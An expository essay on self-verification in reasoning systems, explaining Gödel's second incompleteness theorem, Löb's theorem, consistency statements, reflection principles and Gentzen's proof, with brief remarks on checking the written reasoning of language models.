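# Can a Reasoning System Verify Its Own Inferences?

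## What it means for a system to check its own reasoning

A reasoning system is anything that derives statements from other statements in an orderly way. Examples include formal theories in mathematical logic, the idealised agents of decision theory, programs that check mathematical proofs, and language models that write out their working before they answer. Self-verification means checking such a system's reasoning using the system's own rules, beliefs or mechanism. The subject goes back to the 1920s, when the mathematician David Hilbert asked for an elementary proof that the axioms of mathematics could never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits what a theory can prove about its own consistency. Philosophers and computer scientists have since asked related questions about agents and machines.

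"Verifying one's own inferences" runs together five questions:

1. Is this step valid, given the lines it uses?
2. Is the whole chain valid, from the premises to the conclusion?
3. Are the premises and rules consistent with one another?
4. Are the conclusions true?
5. Did the mechanism that did the checking work properly?

### A derivation with nothing wrong in it

Take three premises: p, p → q ("if p then q") and ¬q ("not q"). Let p be "the alarm rang" and q "the guard woke". Someone who accepts all three can write down a derivation, which is a finite list of formulas, each of them a premise or axiom or else the result of applying a stated rule to earlier lines:

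1. p (premise)
2. p → q (premise)
3. q (from 1 and 2)
4. ¬q (premise)
5. q ∨ r, "q or r" (from 3)
6. r (from 4 and 5)

A checker that goes through this list line by line finds no mistake. Line 3 uses modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B. Line 5 weakens q to "q or r", and line 6 removes q because line 4 is its negation. No line relies on one that comes later or is missing. Yet r can be any statement, including 0 = 1, because in ordinary logic contradictory premises imply every statement in the language.

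The problem lies in the premises, which a step check never compares with each other. Finding it requires checking whether p, p → q and ¬q can all be true at once. They cannot, because the first two imply q. Premises and rules are consistent if no derivation from them ends in a contradiction. A single derivation that does is enough to disprove consistency, but finding many that don't is not enough to prove it. For example, someone who had read only the first three lines above would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

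Consistent premises can still be false. Without ¬q, the other two premises are consistent, but whether the guard woke still depends on whether the alarm rang and whether that alarm wakes that guard, and the derivation can't establish either fact. Logicians call a system sound if everything derivable in it is true. A sound system is also consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

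A faulty chain of reasoning can also end in a true conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) survey ways to grade the written working of language models in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. They cite the ProcessBench benchmark, on which the rate of faulty working with a correct answer reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics problems. One explanation they give is that the model guesses the answer straight from the question, without using the steps in between.

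For a formal derivation, asking whether each step is valid is nearly the same as asking whether the whole chain is valid, since a list in which every line passes is a valid chain. The answers can differ when a checker takes one step at a time and assumes that the earlier ones are correct. Suppose someone subtracts 5 from 12, writes 8, and then doubles 8 to get 16. The doubling is correct, but it starts from a wrong number. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call the doubling an "accumulation error", a step that is valid in isolation but rests on at least one wrong premise from earlier in the chain. The subtraction is a "native error", a fault in the step itself. To tell the two apart, their method records which earlier steps each step depends on, checks each step on its own, and then follows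 the links back.

All of this assumes that the checker works properly. Alan Turing (1950), replying to the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, distinguished two kinds of mistake. An "error of functioning" occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. An "error of conclusion" occurs when the machine types a false proposition, which it may do while working exactly as designed. It might, for example, type "0 = 1" repeatedly. Turing added that philosophers tend to discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and by definition cannot malfunction. A formal theory is a similar abstraction, so it cannot malfunction either, but whatever carries out the check can, whether it is a computer, a neural network or a person with a pencil. If a faulty computer passed a version of the list above with ¬p at line 3, the premises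 and rules would be unaffected, but the computer's verdict would be worthless.

In philosophy, a set of beliefs is "coherent" if the beliefs fit together. Beliefs that someone simply holds must be logically consistent, and beliefs that come in degrees must obey the laws of probability. A forecaster who is 70% confident of rain and 50% confident of no rain is incoherent, though either number would be acceptable alone. Lee and Hockenmaier use the word for something closer to how well the steps in a chain of reasoning connect. In their sense, the step "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier explains where the 42 came from.

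### Internal and external checks

An internal check, or self-verification, uses the rules, beliefs or mechanism of the system being checked. An external check comes from something whose correctness does not depend on that system.

Theories, agents and language models have little in common, but the same five questions apply to all of them because each has starting points, a way of reasoning from them, and conclusions that can be true or false. The system's "own means" differ in each case. A theory has axioms and rules, and an internal check is a derivation, within the theory, of a statement about the theory's derivations. An agent has beliefs and a way of revising them and acting on them, and it can use these to examine those same beliefs and methods. Some authors also require reflective consistency, meaning that the agent would not choose to replace its way of reasoning after examining it.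 A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and its internal check is usually another run of the same network over its own earlier output.

| | Formal theory | Idealised agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Does the line follow by a stated rule? | Does this belief follow from the ones it rests on? | Does this sentence follow from the sentences it uses? |
| Chain | Is the list a derivation? | Is there support all the way down? | Does any step rest on an earlier mistake? |
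| Consistency | Can any derivation end in 0 = 1? | Are the beliefs coherent? | Do the model's premises and answers contradict each other? |
| Truth | Is the theory sound? | Are the beliefs true? | Are the answers correct? |
| Functioning | Arises only for whoever or whatever runs the check | Does the agent reason the way it believes it does? | Did the network and its hardware run as intended, and did the written steps produce the answer? |

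The last cell raises a difficulty that does not arise for theories. A theory's reasoning consists entirely of its derivation, whereas a language model also has internal states that nobody reads directly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging models by "externalized reasoning", meaning observable intermediate steps that someone can inspect, check or reuse. It proposes two separate targets, validity and faithfulness. Lee and Hockenmaier document several uses of "faithfulness"; here, written reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents the process inside the model. A chain of steps can be valid and still have played no part in producing the answer. In that case, even a careful check of the written steps can establish only that the text is valid, because it does not examine the process that produced the answer.

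Internal checks also have a weakness that is easy to show. In the alarm example, r could have been the sentence "these premises are consistent". An inconsistent system of ordinary logic proves every statement in its language, including the statement that it is consistent, if its language can express that. A system's proof of its own consistency is therefore not enough to show that it is consistent.

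External checks are harder to find than they seem, because a check from outside a system may still depend on that system. For example, a mathematician might reasonably want to use set theory to certify the standard theory of the natural numbers, since set theory is far stronger. But set theory contains a translation of that arithmetic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that if one theory translates into another in this way and the second is consistent, then so is the first. A contradiction in arithmetic would therefore be a contradiction in set theory too, so set theory can be trusted to certify arithmetic only if arithmetic is already consistent.

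An external check on a language model can also be partly internal. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, is a good external judge of mathematical steps. But Mukherjee and colleagues point out that someone must first translate the model's prose into formal language, which is difficult. If the same model does the translating, that part of the check is internal.

### How arithmetic can express facts about derivations

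Formal theories allow an exact treatment of these questions. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. A mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly, so a mechanical procedure can also decide whether a list of formulas is a derivation. T ⊢ A means that A is derivable in T.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers. ("First-order" means that its variables range over numbers only, never over sets or properties of numbers.) Its language has a constant 0, a successor sign ′ that leads from each number to the next, signs for addition and multiplication, and the logical vocabulary. The number 2 is 0′′. A handful of axioms fix how the signs behave, among them x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. These two are enough to derive 1 + 1 = 2. The second gives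 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′, and substitution gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. PA also has the axioms of induction:

[φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x′))] → ∀x φ(x)

Under PA's induction axioms, if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. PA has one such axiom for each formula φ, so it has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

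PA is about numbers and has no vocabulary for formulas or derivations. Gödel got round this by giving every formula a number. In the scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* sets out, each symbol first receives a number of its own: 0 gets 1, the successor sign gets 2, the equals sign gets 5. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers serve as exponents on the successive primes:

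2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way, so decoding is as mechanical as coding. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and hence the expression 0′. A derivation is a list of formulas, so it can be coded the same way, with the codes of its lines as exponents and some convention to distinguish lists from single formulas. The numbers are very large, but nobody has to write them out. A list whose only line is 0 = 0 would get 2 to the power 2430, which has 732 digits.

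Facts about formulas now have arithmetical counterparts. There is, for instance, a formula M(x, y, z) that is true exactly when x codes some A, y codes A → B, and z codes B. That is modus ponens as a relation between three numbers. With enough formulas of this kind one can build the three on which most of the theory of self-verification rests:

- Proof(n, A): the number n codes a derivation of A.
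- Prov(A): some number codes a derivation of A, or ∃n Proof(n, A).
- Con(T): no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in T, or ∀n ¬Proof(n, 0 = 1). This is the same as ¬Prov(0 = 1).

Strictly, A's code number stands in for A. Choosing 0 = 1 loses no generality, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

A finite computation settles Proof(n, A) for any given n and A. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes the check. One tests whether each line of the list that n codes is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of finitely many permitted rules, then checks whether the last line is A. Prov(A) requires a search with no upper limit. One can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if A has a derivation, the search will reach it. If A has none, the search runs forever, and the failures so far never guarantee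 that the next number will fail too. The encyclopedia's list of coded notions runs from "x is a constant" to "x is a derivation of y" and ends with provability, the only undecidable notion on the list.

For any particular number that does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in T, such as 2430, a computer can confirm that it does not. Con(T) is a single sentence stating that no number codes such a derivation. Logicians treat it as the standard expression of T's consistency. Artemov (2026) disputes this in *Provability of Consistency*, arguing that Con(T) is stronger than what Hilbert meant, namely that no finite sequence of formulas is a derivation of a contradiction.

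### The derivability conditions

How much can a theory establish about its own Prov? In 1955 Martin Löb isolated three properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* presents as a simplification of a more complicated set that Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939. PA has all three:

- D1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ Prov(A). Whatever the theory proves, it also proves to be provable.
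- D2: T ⊢ Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)). The theory proves that its provable statements are closed under modus ponens.
- D3: T ⊢ Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)). The theory proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

(Numbering varies. The encyclopedia's entry on the incompleteness theorems has D2 and D3 the other way round.)

D1 holds because a derivation of A is a finite object with some code n. Confirming that n codes a derivation of A is a finite calculation, and T contains enough arithmetic to reproduce the calculation as a derivation of Proof(n, A). T can then derive "some number codes a derivation of A" in one step. D2 requires T to prove that writing out a derivation of A → B, then a derivation of A, and then B as the last line always gives a derivation of B. D3 is the argument for D1 carried out inside T, and it needs more arithmetic than D1 does. Grobner notes that D3 can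 fail for weaker theories such as Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction.

D1 guarantees that if A is derivable, so is Prov(A), but it does not make the implication A → Prov(A) derivable. None of the three conditions leads from Prov(A) back to A. A theory that meets them can confirm each step of any derivation in it, and so the whole derivation. To establish that the results of those derivations hold, it would also need statements of the form Prov(A) → A, the simplest of what logicians call reflection principles. When A is 0 = 1, which PA refutes, this principle is equivalent to Con(PA).

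## Why a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency statement

PA can confirm any derivation carried out in PA, and it can express its own consistency in one sentence, Con(PA). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove that sentence unless PA is inconsistent. The theorem applies to any theory T that meets these conditions:

- T is consistent.
- A program can list T's axioms.
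- T contains enough arithmetic to reason about coded derivations.
- Con(T) uses a standard Prov, one that satisfies D1 to D3.

Under these conditions, T does not prove Con(T).

"Enough arithmetic" means rather less than PA. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) checks the theorem in Lean for every consistent theory that includes IΣ₁, a fragment of PA that allows induction only for formulas of roughly the form "there is a number with property P", where a calculation can check P. It also checks that if T proves no false statements of that form, T does not prove ¬Con(T) either. The condition about listing axioms matters too. *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cheng, 2020) cites an extension of PA, due to Karl-Georg Niebergall, that proves its own consistency statement, but no program can list that theory's theorems.

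### The proof

The proof needs a sentence G that T can prove equivalent to ¬Prov(G). To build it, take any formula with one free variable x and put the formula's own code number in place of x. If n is the code of the formula, let s(n) be the code of the resulting sentence. A simple program computes s, so T can calculate its values. Now let m be the code of the formula ¬Prov(s(x)), and put m in place of x:

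G is the sentence ¬Prov(s(m)).

By definition, s(m) is the code of the sentence obtained by substituting m into the formula with code m. That sentence is G. T proves that s(m) has this value, so T ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

Popular accounts describe G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into this, because the equivalence guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value. The proof needs nothing more. Each of the following lines is derivable in T:

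1. G → ¬Prov(G) (half of the equivalence)
2. Prov(G → ¬Prov(G)) (D1, from line 1)
3. Prov(G) → Prov(¬Prov(G)) (D2, from line 2)
4. Prov(G) → Prov(Prov(G)) (D3)
5. Prov(Prov(G)) → (Prov(¬Prov(G)) → Prov(0 = 1)) (a statement and its negation together imply 0 = 1; apply D1 to that fact, then D2 twice)
6. Prov(G) → Prov(0 = 1) (from 3, 4 and 5)
7. Con(T) → ¬Prov(G) (line 6 reversed, since Con(T) is ¬Prov(0 = 1))
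8. Con(T) → G (from 7 and the other half of the equivalence)

Suppose T also proved Con(T). Then line 8 and modus ponens would give a derivation of G. By D1, T would prove Prov(G). By line 1, T would also prove ¬Prov(G). T would therefore be inconsistent, so a consistent T has no derivation of Con(T). (D1 to D3 also yield Löb's theorem, which extends this result from 0 = 1 to every sentence.)

### Would the certificate have been worth anything?

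If T were inconsistent, it would also prove Con(T), so a proof of Con(T) within T could not reassure anyone who doubted T's consistency. What, then, do we lose because of the theorem?

The objection is stronger than it looks, because if a theory T has enough arithmetic and a standard Prov, a derivation of Con(T) would show that T is inconsistent. The proof above turns any such derivation into a derivation of a contradiction. A consistent theory can also prove its own inconsistency. Suppose PA is consistent, and let T' be PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA). T' is consistent too, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the proof above rules out. Yet T' proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that T' is inconsistent, since every derivation in PA is also a derivation in T'.

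In the early 1920s, L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl were attacking ordinary mathematics for treating infinite totalities as if they were given objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert responded by trying to justify the disputed methods with "finitary" ones that his critics could accept, rather than relying on the disputed methods themselves. Finitary reasoning deals with concrete signs that a person can survey completely. For example, one can see that 11 followed by 111 gives the same string of strokes as 111 followed by 11. Formulas and derivations are also strings of signs, even when the formulas concern infinite sets. Hilbert therefore hoped for a finitary proof that no derivation in a theory using the disputed methods ends in a contradiction.

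A finitary consistency proof would have established more than the absence of contradictions. Suppose a strong theory T proves that f(n) = 0 for every number n, where f is a function that a simple program computes. If f(17) were not 0, a finite calculation would show it. That calculation could be carried out in T, so T would contradict itself. So if T is consistent, every claim of this kind that it proves is true, even if the proof uses doubtful methods. Someone with a finitary proof of T's consistency could therefore use T's infinite methods as a shortcut to such results without believing in infinite sets.

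A proof of Con(T) in a weaker theory, F, avoids the vacuity objection because people trust F for independent reasons. The second incompleteness theorem still rules it out. If T can carry out all of F's reasoning, then T proves whatever F proves, so a proof of Con(T) in F would also give a proof of Con(T) in T, and a consistent T has none. I think this fully answers the objection. A proof of Con(T) in T would have been worthless as evidence, but its impossibility also excludes proofs in such weaker theories, which would have had value.

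John von Neumann saw the consequence soon after hearing Gödel announce the first incompleteness theorem in Königsberg in September 1930, and he wrote to Gödel with the second theorem, which Gödel had already found. Gödel was more cautious, and his 1931 paper left open whether some finitary methods lie outside the formal theories in question. Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays also regarded the matter as unsettled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone has accepted since about 1934 that PA can reproduce all the methods that counted as finitary before Gödel's results.

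### How the wording of consistency matters

The theorem concerns one sentence, Con(T), and there are other ways to express consistency in arithmetic. Two formulas can be true of exactly the same sentences and still differ in what T can prove about them. J. Barkley Rosser supplied the best-known example in 1936. In his sense, A is provable when:

some number y codes a derivation of A, and no number smaller than y codes a derivation of ¬A.

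If T is consistent, this definition picks out exactly the sentences that T proves, because T never proves both a sentence and its negation. But T can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. T has a derivation of ¬(0 = 1) with some code k. Any derivation of 0 = 1 with a code larger than k fails Rosser's test, because k is smaller and codes a derivation of the negation. T can also prove case by case that no number up to k codes a derivation of 0 = 1.

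Few logicians find this reassuring, because the check stops at k. If a theory is inconsistent but its first derivation of 0 = 1 has a code larger than k, its Rosser consistency statement is still true. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, objects that proofs of this kind "change the subject", since they show that 0 = 1 lacks some other property that happens to coincide with provability. A related approach alters the theory instead of the formula, by not counting a derivation if an equally short or shorter one has the opposite conclusion. Whittle points out that Gottlob Frege's inconsistent logical system would become consistent if altered in this way. Proving an altered theory consistent therefore does not answer the original question of whether the unaltered theory is consistent.

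The proof of the second theorem works for the standard definition of provability but not for Rosser's. Cheng reports that every Rosser predicate violates D2 or D3, so the argument fails somewhere between lines 3 and 5. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen has argued that a genuine provability predicate need not satisfy the derivability conditions, which would allow consistency proofs that use predicates like Rosser's. But according to the entry on Hilbert's program, Hilbert would probably not have accepted the unusual conceptions of provability that these proofs require.

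Solomon Feferman's analysis of 1960 located another source of the problem. Feferman kept the coding and the rules of logic fixed and varied only the formula that describes T's axioms. For theories that extend PA, he proved that the second theorem holds whenever this formula is existential, which is roughly the form that a program for listing the axioms would give it. That is much easier to check than D1 to D3. He also found a description of the axioms for which the theorem fails. In the case of PA, it counts x as an axiom when:

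x is one of PA's usual axioms, and the usual axioms with codes up to that of x are consistent together.

If PA is consistent, this description picks out exactly the usual axioms. For each of them, PA can prove that it qualifies, because PA can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. PA can also prove that the axioms, described this way, never lead to a contradiction. A derivation uses only finitely many axioms, and the one with the largest code qualifies only if it and all the earlier ones are consistent together. The resulting predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. Its consistency proof is no more reassuring than Rosser's, because the description already excludes any axiom that would create a contradiction.

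In 1973 Robert Jeroslow showed that a version of the theorem needs fewer conditions. His version does not need D2, the condition about modus ponens, but as *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) notes, it needs a slightly stronger form of the condition that provable sentences are provably provable. Saitou and Noguchi give a short form of the argument, using a sentence J for which T proves J ↔ Prov(¬J). The stronger condition gives J → Prov(J), so J implies that both J and ¬J are provable. If T could prove that no sentence is provable together with its negation, T would prove ¬J. By D1 it would then prove Prov(¬J), and therefore J, so it would be inconsistent.

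This version concerns the statement "no sentence is provable together with its negation", not Con(T). *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) stresses that the two can differ if D2 fails. A predicate due to Andrzej Mostowski illustrates the difference. Under it, A is provable if some number codes a derivation of A and does not code a derivation of 0 = 1. No number can both code a derivation of 0 = 1 and not code one, so T proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable in this sense. But Jeroslow's argument still applies, so T cannot prove that no sentence is provable in this sense together with its negation.

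Gödel's original consistency statement was a third one, "some sentence is not provable". *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi 2019) shows that D1 to D3 are not enough to make this statement unprovable. For the ordinary Prov of PA, though, PA proves that all three statements are equivalent. The differences matter mainly when someone offers a consistency proof that relies on an unusual definition of provability.

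### Gentzen's proof from outside

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a principle that PA cannot prove, a form of induction along an ordering that continues beyond the natural numbers. The ordering starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on, then continues with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and taller towers of ω. These are called ordinals, and ε₀ is the first one beyond all the finite towers. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, and a simple program can determine which of two notations stands for the smaller ordinal.

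Descending through this ordering always comes to an end, although there may be no limit on the number of steps known in advance. From ω, for instance, the first step down must lead to a finite number. It could be a million or a trillion, but once it is chosen, only that many steps remain. Gentzen's induction principle is:

[∀α (∀β < α φ(β) → φ(α))] → ∀α φ(α)

Here α and β range over the ordinals below ε₀, and φ has no quantifiers, so a calculation can check it in each case. If φ holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε₀. Equivalently, if φ fails for any ordinal below ε₀, there is a smallest such ordinal.

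To prove PA consistent, Gentzen assigned each derivation in PA an ordinal below ε₀ as a measure of its complexity. He then showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this procedure would produce an endless descent through the ordinals below ε₀, which the induction principle rules out, so PA has no derivation of a contradiction. Apart from the induction principle, the argument needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of calculation that many logicians identify with Hilbert's finitary reasoning.

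Gentzen's theory proves PA consistent, but whether it is stronger than PA depends on how strength is measured. It does not contain PA, because it lacks induction for arbitrary formulas, and PA does not contain it. Yet Cheng explains that PA can be translated into Gentzen's theory and not the other way round, so Gentzen's is stronger in that sense. The translation also means that a contradiction in PA would produce one in Gentzen's theory, so his proof is no safer in this respect than one in set theory. It does offer a different reason to believe PA consistent, because a person can consider whether descents below ε₀ always end without first accepting induction for formulas that quantify over all numbers.

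Gentzen called his use of this induction "indisputable", but whether it counts as finitary is still debated. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, observes that Hilbert's strategy was to eliminate the infinite from formal proofs, but that the consistency proof lets it back in "through a back door". Gentzen's argument will not convince someone who doubts that all descents below ε₀ end. His theory cannot settle the doubt by proving its own consistency, since the second theorem applies to it too. Still, the proof identifies quite precisely what one has to accept, which is induction up to ε₀. PA can prove the induction principle up to any particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself.

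### From "no derivation" to "no grounds"

Many readers of Gödel's theorem infer from "T does not prove Con(T)" that nobody reasoning within T can have grounds to think T consistent. The philosopher Haim Gaifman comes close to this inference in a passage that Whittle quotes. He argues that if a computer can know only what it can prove, it cannot know that it is consistent, and that human "self-reflection cannot encompass the whole of our reasoning".

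If a computer by definition knows only the theorems of T, it does not know Con(T). Drawing the same conclusion about people requires the further premise that derivations in T are the only grounds they can have. That premise is hard to defend, because nobody accepts the axioms of PA because they derived them from something else in PA. People usually accept them because they seem true of the natural numbers. This supports a short argument for consistency: the axioms are true, the rules lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is false, so no derivation ends in 0 = 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the incompleteness theorems says that the second theorem does not rule out showing a theory's consistency by a conclusive argument, and that for many theories this is "perfectly possible".

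PA cannot reproduce the short argument, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. Anyone who gives the argument therefore goes beyond PA, though arguably only as far as accepting PA already commits them to going. Whittle starts from the thought that someone who accepts a theory would seem to accept its consistency as well. The short argument will not persuade someone who doubts the axioms, since it assumes that they are true. It gives people who already trust PA grounds for believing it consistent, whereas Hilbert was trying to convince people who distrusted the infinite methods of mathematics.

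Whittle also questions how far the theorem reaches. The theorem concerns a coded arithmetical sentence, and he develops theories with a new predicate that means "provable in this very theory". Some of these theories can prove their own consistency in those terms. Artemov's objection to Con(T) as a translation of Hilbert's question would also limit the theorem's scope. But suppose a program could list everything a consistent person is able to prove, and the resulting theory T met the theorem's other conditions. That person could still have good reasons to believe T is consistent, but could not turn them into a proof of Con(T).

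## Löb's theorem: why a system cannot endorse its own proofs in general

To endorse all of its own proofs, a theory T would have to prove the reflection principle Prov(A) → A for every sentence A. When A is 0 = 1, this amounts to proving Con(T). But PA, for example, would also have to prove "if PA proves that there are infinitely many twin primes, then there are infinitely many twin primes". Anyone who thinks PA is sound will accept that statement, whatever they believe about twin primes. Yet Löb showed in 1955 that a theory like PA proves only the trivial instances, those where it already proves A.

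Löb's theorem came out of Henkin's question about whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb's *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* considers such a sentence H, for which T ⊢ H ↔ Prov(H). Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and a consistent T cannot prove it. H is harder to judge because it could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, and neither option leads to an obvious contradiction.

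Löb's answer follows from a general result. Suppose that T contains enough arithmetic and that its Prov satisfies D1 to D3. Then:

If T ⊢ Prov(A) → A, then T ⊢ A.

Half of H's equivalence is Prov(H) → H, so T proves H.

### Löb's proof, line by line

The proof needs a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to Prov(L) → A. The construction is the one that produced G. Take the formula Prov(s(x)) → A, and put its own code number in place of x. L then amounts to "if L is provable, then A". Now assume that T proves Prov(A) → A. Each of these lines is derivable in T:

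1. L → (Prov(L) → A) (half of the equivalence)
2. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → A)) (D1, from line 1)
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A) (D2, from line 2)
4. Prov(Prov(L) → A) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)) (D2)
5. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)) (D3)
6. Prov(L) → Prov(A) (from 3, 4 and 5)
7. Prov(A) → A (the assumption)
8. Prov(L) → A (from 6 and 7)
9. L (from 8 and the other half of the equivalence)
10. Prov(L) (D1, from line 9)
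11. A (from 8 and 10)

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. Without it, the argument gets only as far as line 6, that if L is provable, so is A. The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then A" and seems to establish any A at all. Curry's paradox needs no assumption at the corresponding step because A follows from "A is true", whereas this proof has to assume that A follows from "A is provable".

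T can also reproduce the argument internally, which gives a formalised version of the theorem: T ⊢ Prov(Prov(A) → A) → Prov(A). Saitou and Noguchi checked both versions in Lean.

Arbital's online entry *Löb's theorem* notes that Gödel's second theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1. The reflection principle for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

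Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second theorem. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, remark that it can be regarded as Gödel's theorem applied to T with the added axiom ¬A. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A. The extended theory then proves ¬Prov(A), the statement that T does not prove A. This is equivalent to the statement that the extended theory is consistent. The extended theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that T proves A.

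By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves an instance Prov(A) → A of the reflection principle only if it proves A, in which case the instance is trivial because A follows from any premise. If T refutes A, the instance is equivalent to Con(T), which T cannot prove. For example, PA cannot even prove "if PA proves 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3". T also cannot prove the instance if it neither proves nor refutes A.

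### A proof in hand and proofs in general

The situation is different for a particular proof. Fix a number n. T always proves Proof(n, A) → A, and there are two cases:

- If n codes a derivation of A, then T can simply carry out that derivation. This gives A, and the implication follows.
- If n does not code a derivation of A, a finite calculation shows this. T reproduces the calculation as a derivation of ¬Proof(n, A), and the implication follows because its first half is false.

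*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023) calls this the "small reflection principle". It holds for every sentence A, including false ones and ones that T can neither prove nor disprove.

Prov(A) → A is equivalent to the statement that Proof(n, A) → A holds for all n. T proves every instance of this statement, but a derivation is finite and cannot go through infinitely many instances. T also cannot run the two-case argument once for an unspecified n, because the first case requires writing out the derivation that n codes, which is possible only for a specific n. T can prove that, for every n, the implication Proof(n, A) → A is provable. But concluding from this that the implication is true for every n requires another reflection principle.

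Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains the gap in terms of non-standard numbers. T's axioms are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they are also true of other structures, which contain extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. If T does not prove A, then in one of these structures A is false and yet some extra element satisfies the formula Proof(x, A). That element does not encode an actual derivation, but T's axioms cannot exclude it, so T cannot derive A from the statement that a proof of A exists.

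Suppose a reliable informant says that a sealed envelope contains a derivation of A in PA. Someone who reasons only in PA can open the envelope and prove A by copying out the derivation. If the envelope stays sealed, they have only Prov(A). They can derive A from this only if PA proves Prov(A) → A, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this only if it already proves A. An agent deciding whether to rely on proofs that a successor has yet to find faces much the same problem.

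A derivation of Prov(A) is still useful. If PA derives Prov(A), then a derivation of A exists, because PA proves no false statements of the form "there is a number with this checkable property". Saitou and Noguchi use the name "Kreisel's condition" for the general property that T proves A whenever it proves Prov(A). T can satisfy this condition without being able to prove the implication Prov(A) → A.

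### Adding the missing principle as an axiom

Let T₀ be PA, which lacks its own reflection principle, and let T₁ be PA with that principle added, meaning every sentence Prov(A) → A, where Prov means provability in PA. T₁ proves Con(PA) and can endorse proofs in PA. But a program can list T₁'s axioms, so T₁ has its own provability predicate, and Löb's theorem prevents T₁ from endorsing its own proofs in general. Adding the reflection principle for T₁ gives T₂, which can't endorse its own proofs in general either.

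Adding only consistency statements has a similar effect. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that if each theory in a sequence adds the consistency statement of the one before, each is strictly stronger than the last. This follows from the second incompleteness theorem, provided that the starting theory never falsely proves that some number has a property that can be checked mechanically for any given number.

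Turing studied these sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, and extended them beyond the finite stages. The union of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on is a theory T_ω. A program can also list the axioms of T_ω, so it too has a gap, which T_ω+1 fills. The sequence can continue through larger ordinals as long as a program can compute with the notation for them.

Turing then proved that for any true statement φ of the form "every number has property P", where a calculation can decide P for each number, the stages up to ω + 1 can be described so that the last stage proves φ. He conjectured that longer sequences would yield every truth of arithmetic. In 1962 Feferman refuted this conjecture for the principle Prov(A) → A but proved it for a stronger principle, uniform reflection. Uniform reflection covers formulas with a variable and states that for every number x, if A(x) is provable, then A(x)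 holds.

Despite this result, a theory cannot reach all arithmetical truth by repeatedly endorsing itself, and a sketch of Turing's construction shows why. Describe a theory U as the union of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, with one extra clause: if some number up to n lacks P, then stage n is U together with Con(U). (The clause refers to the description that contains it, which the method behind G and L allows.) Since φ, the statement that every number has P, is true, the clause never applies and U is just T_ω. The next stage contains Con(U) and can prove φ as follows. If φ were false, the clause would apply and U would contain its own consistency statement, which would make U inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But U is consistent by Con(U), so φ is true.

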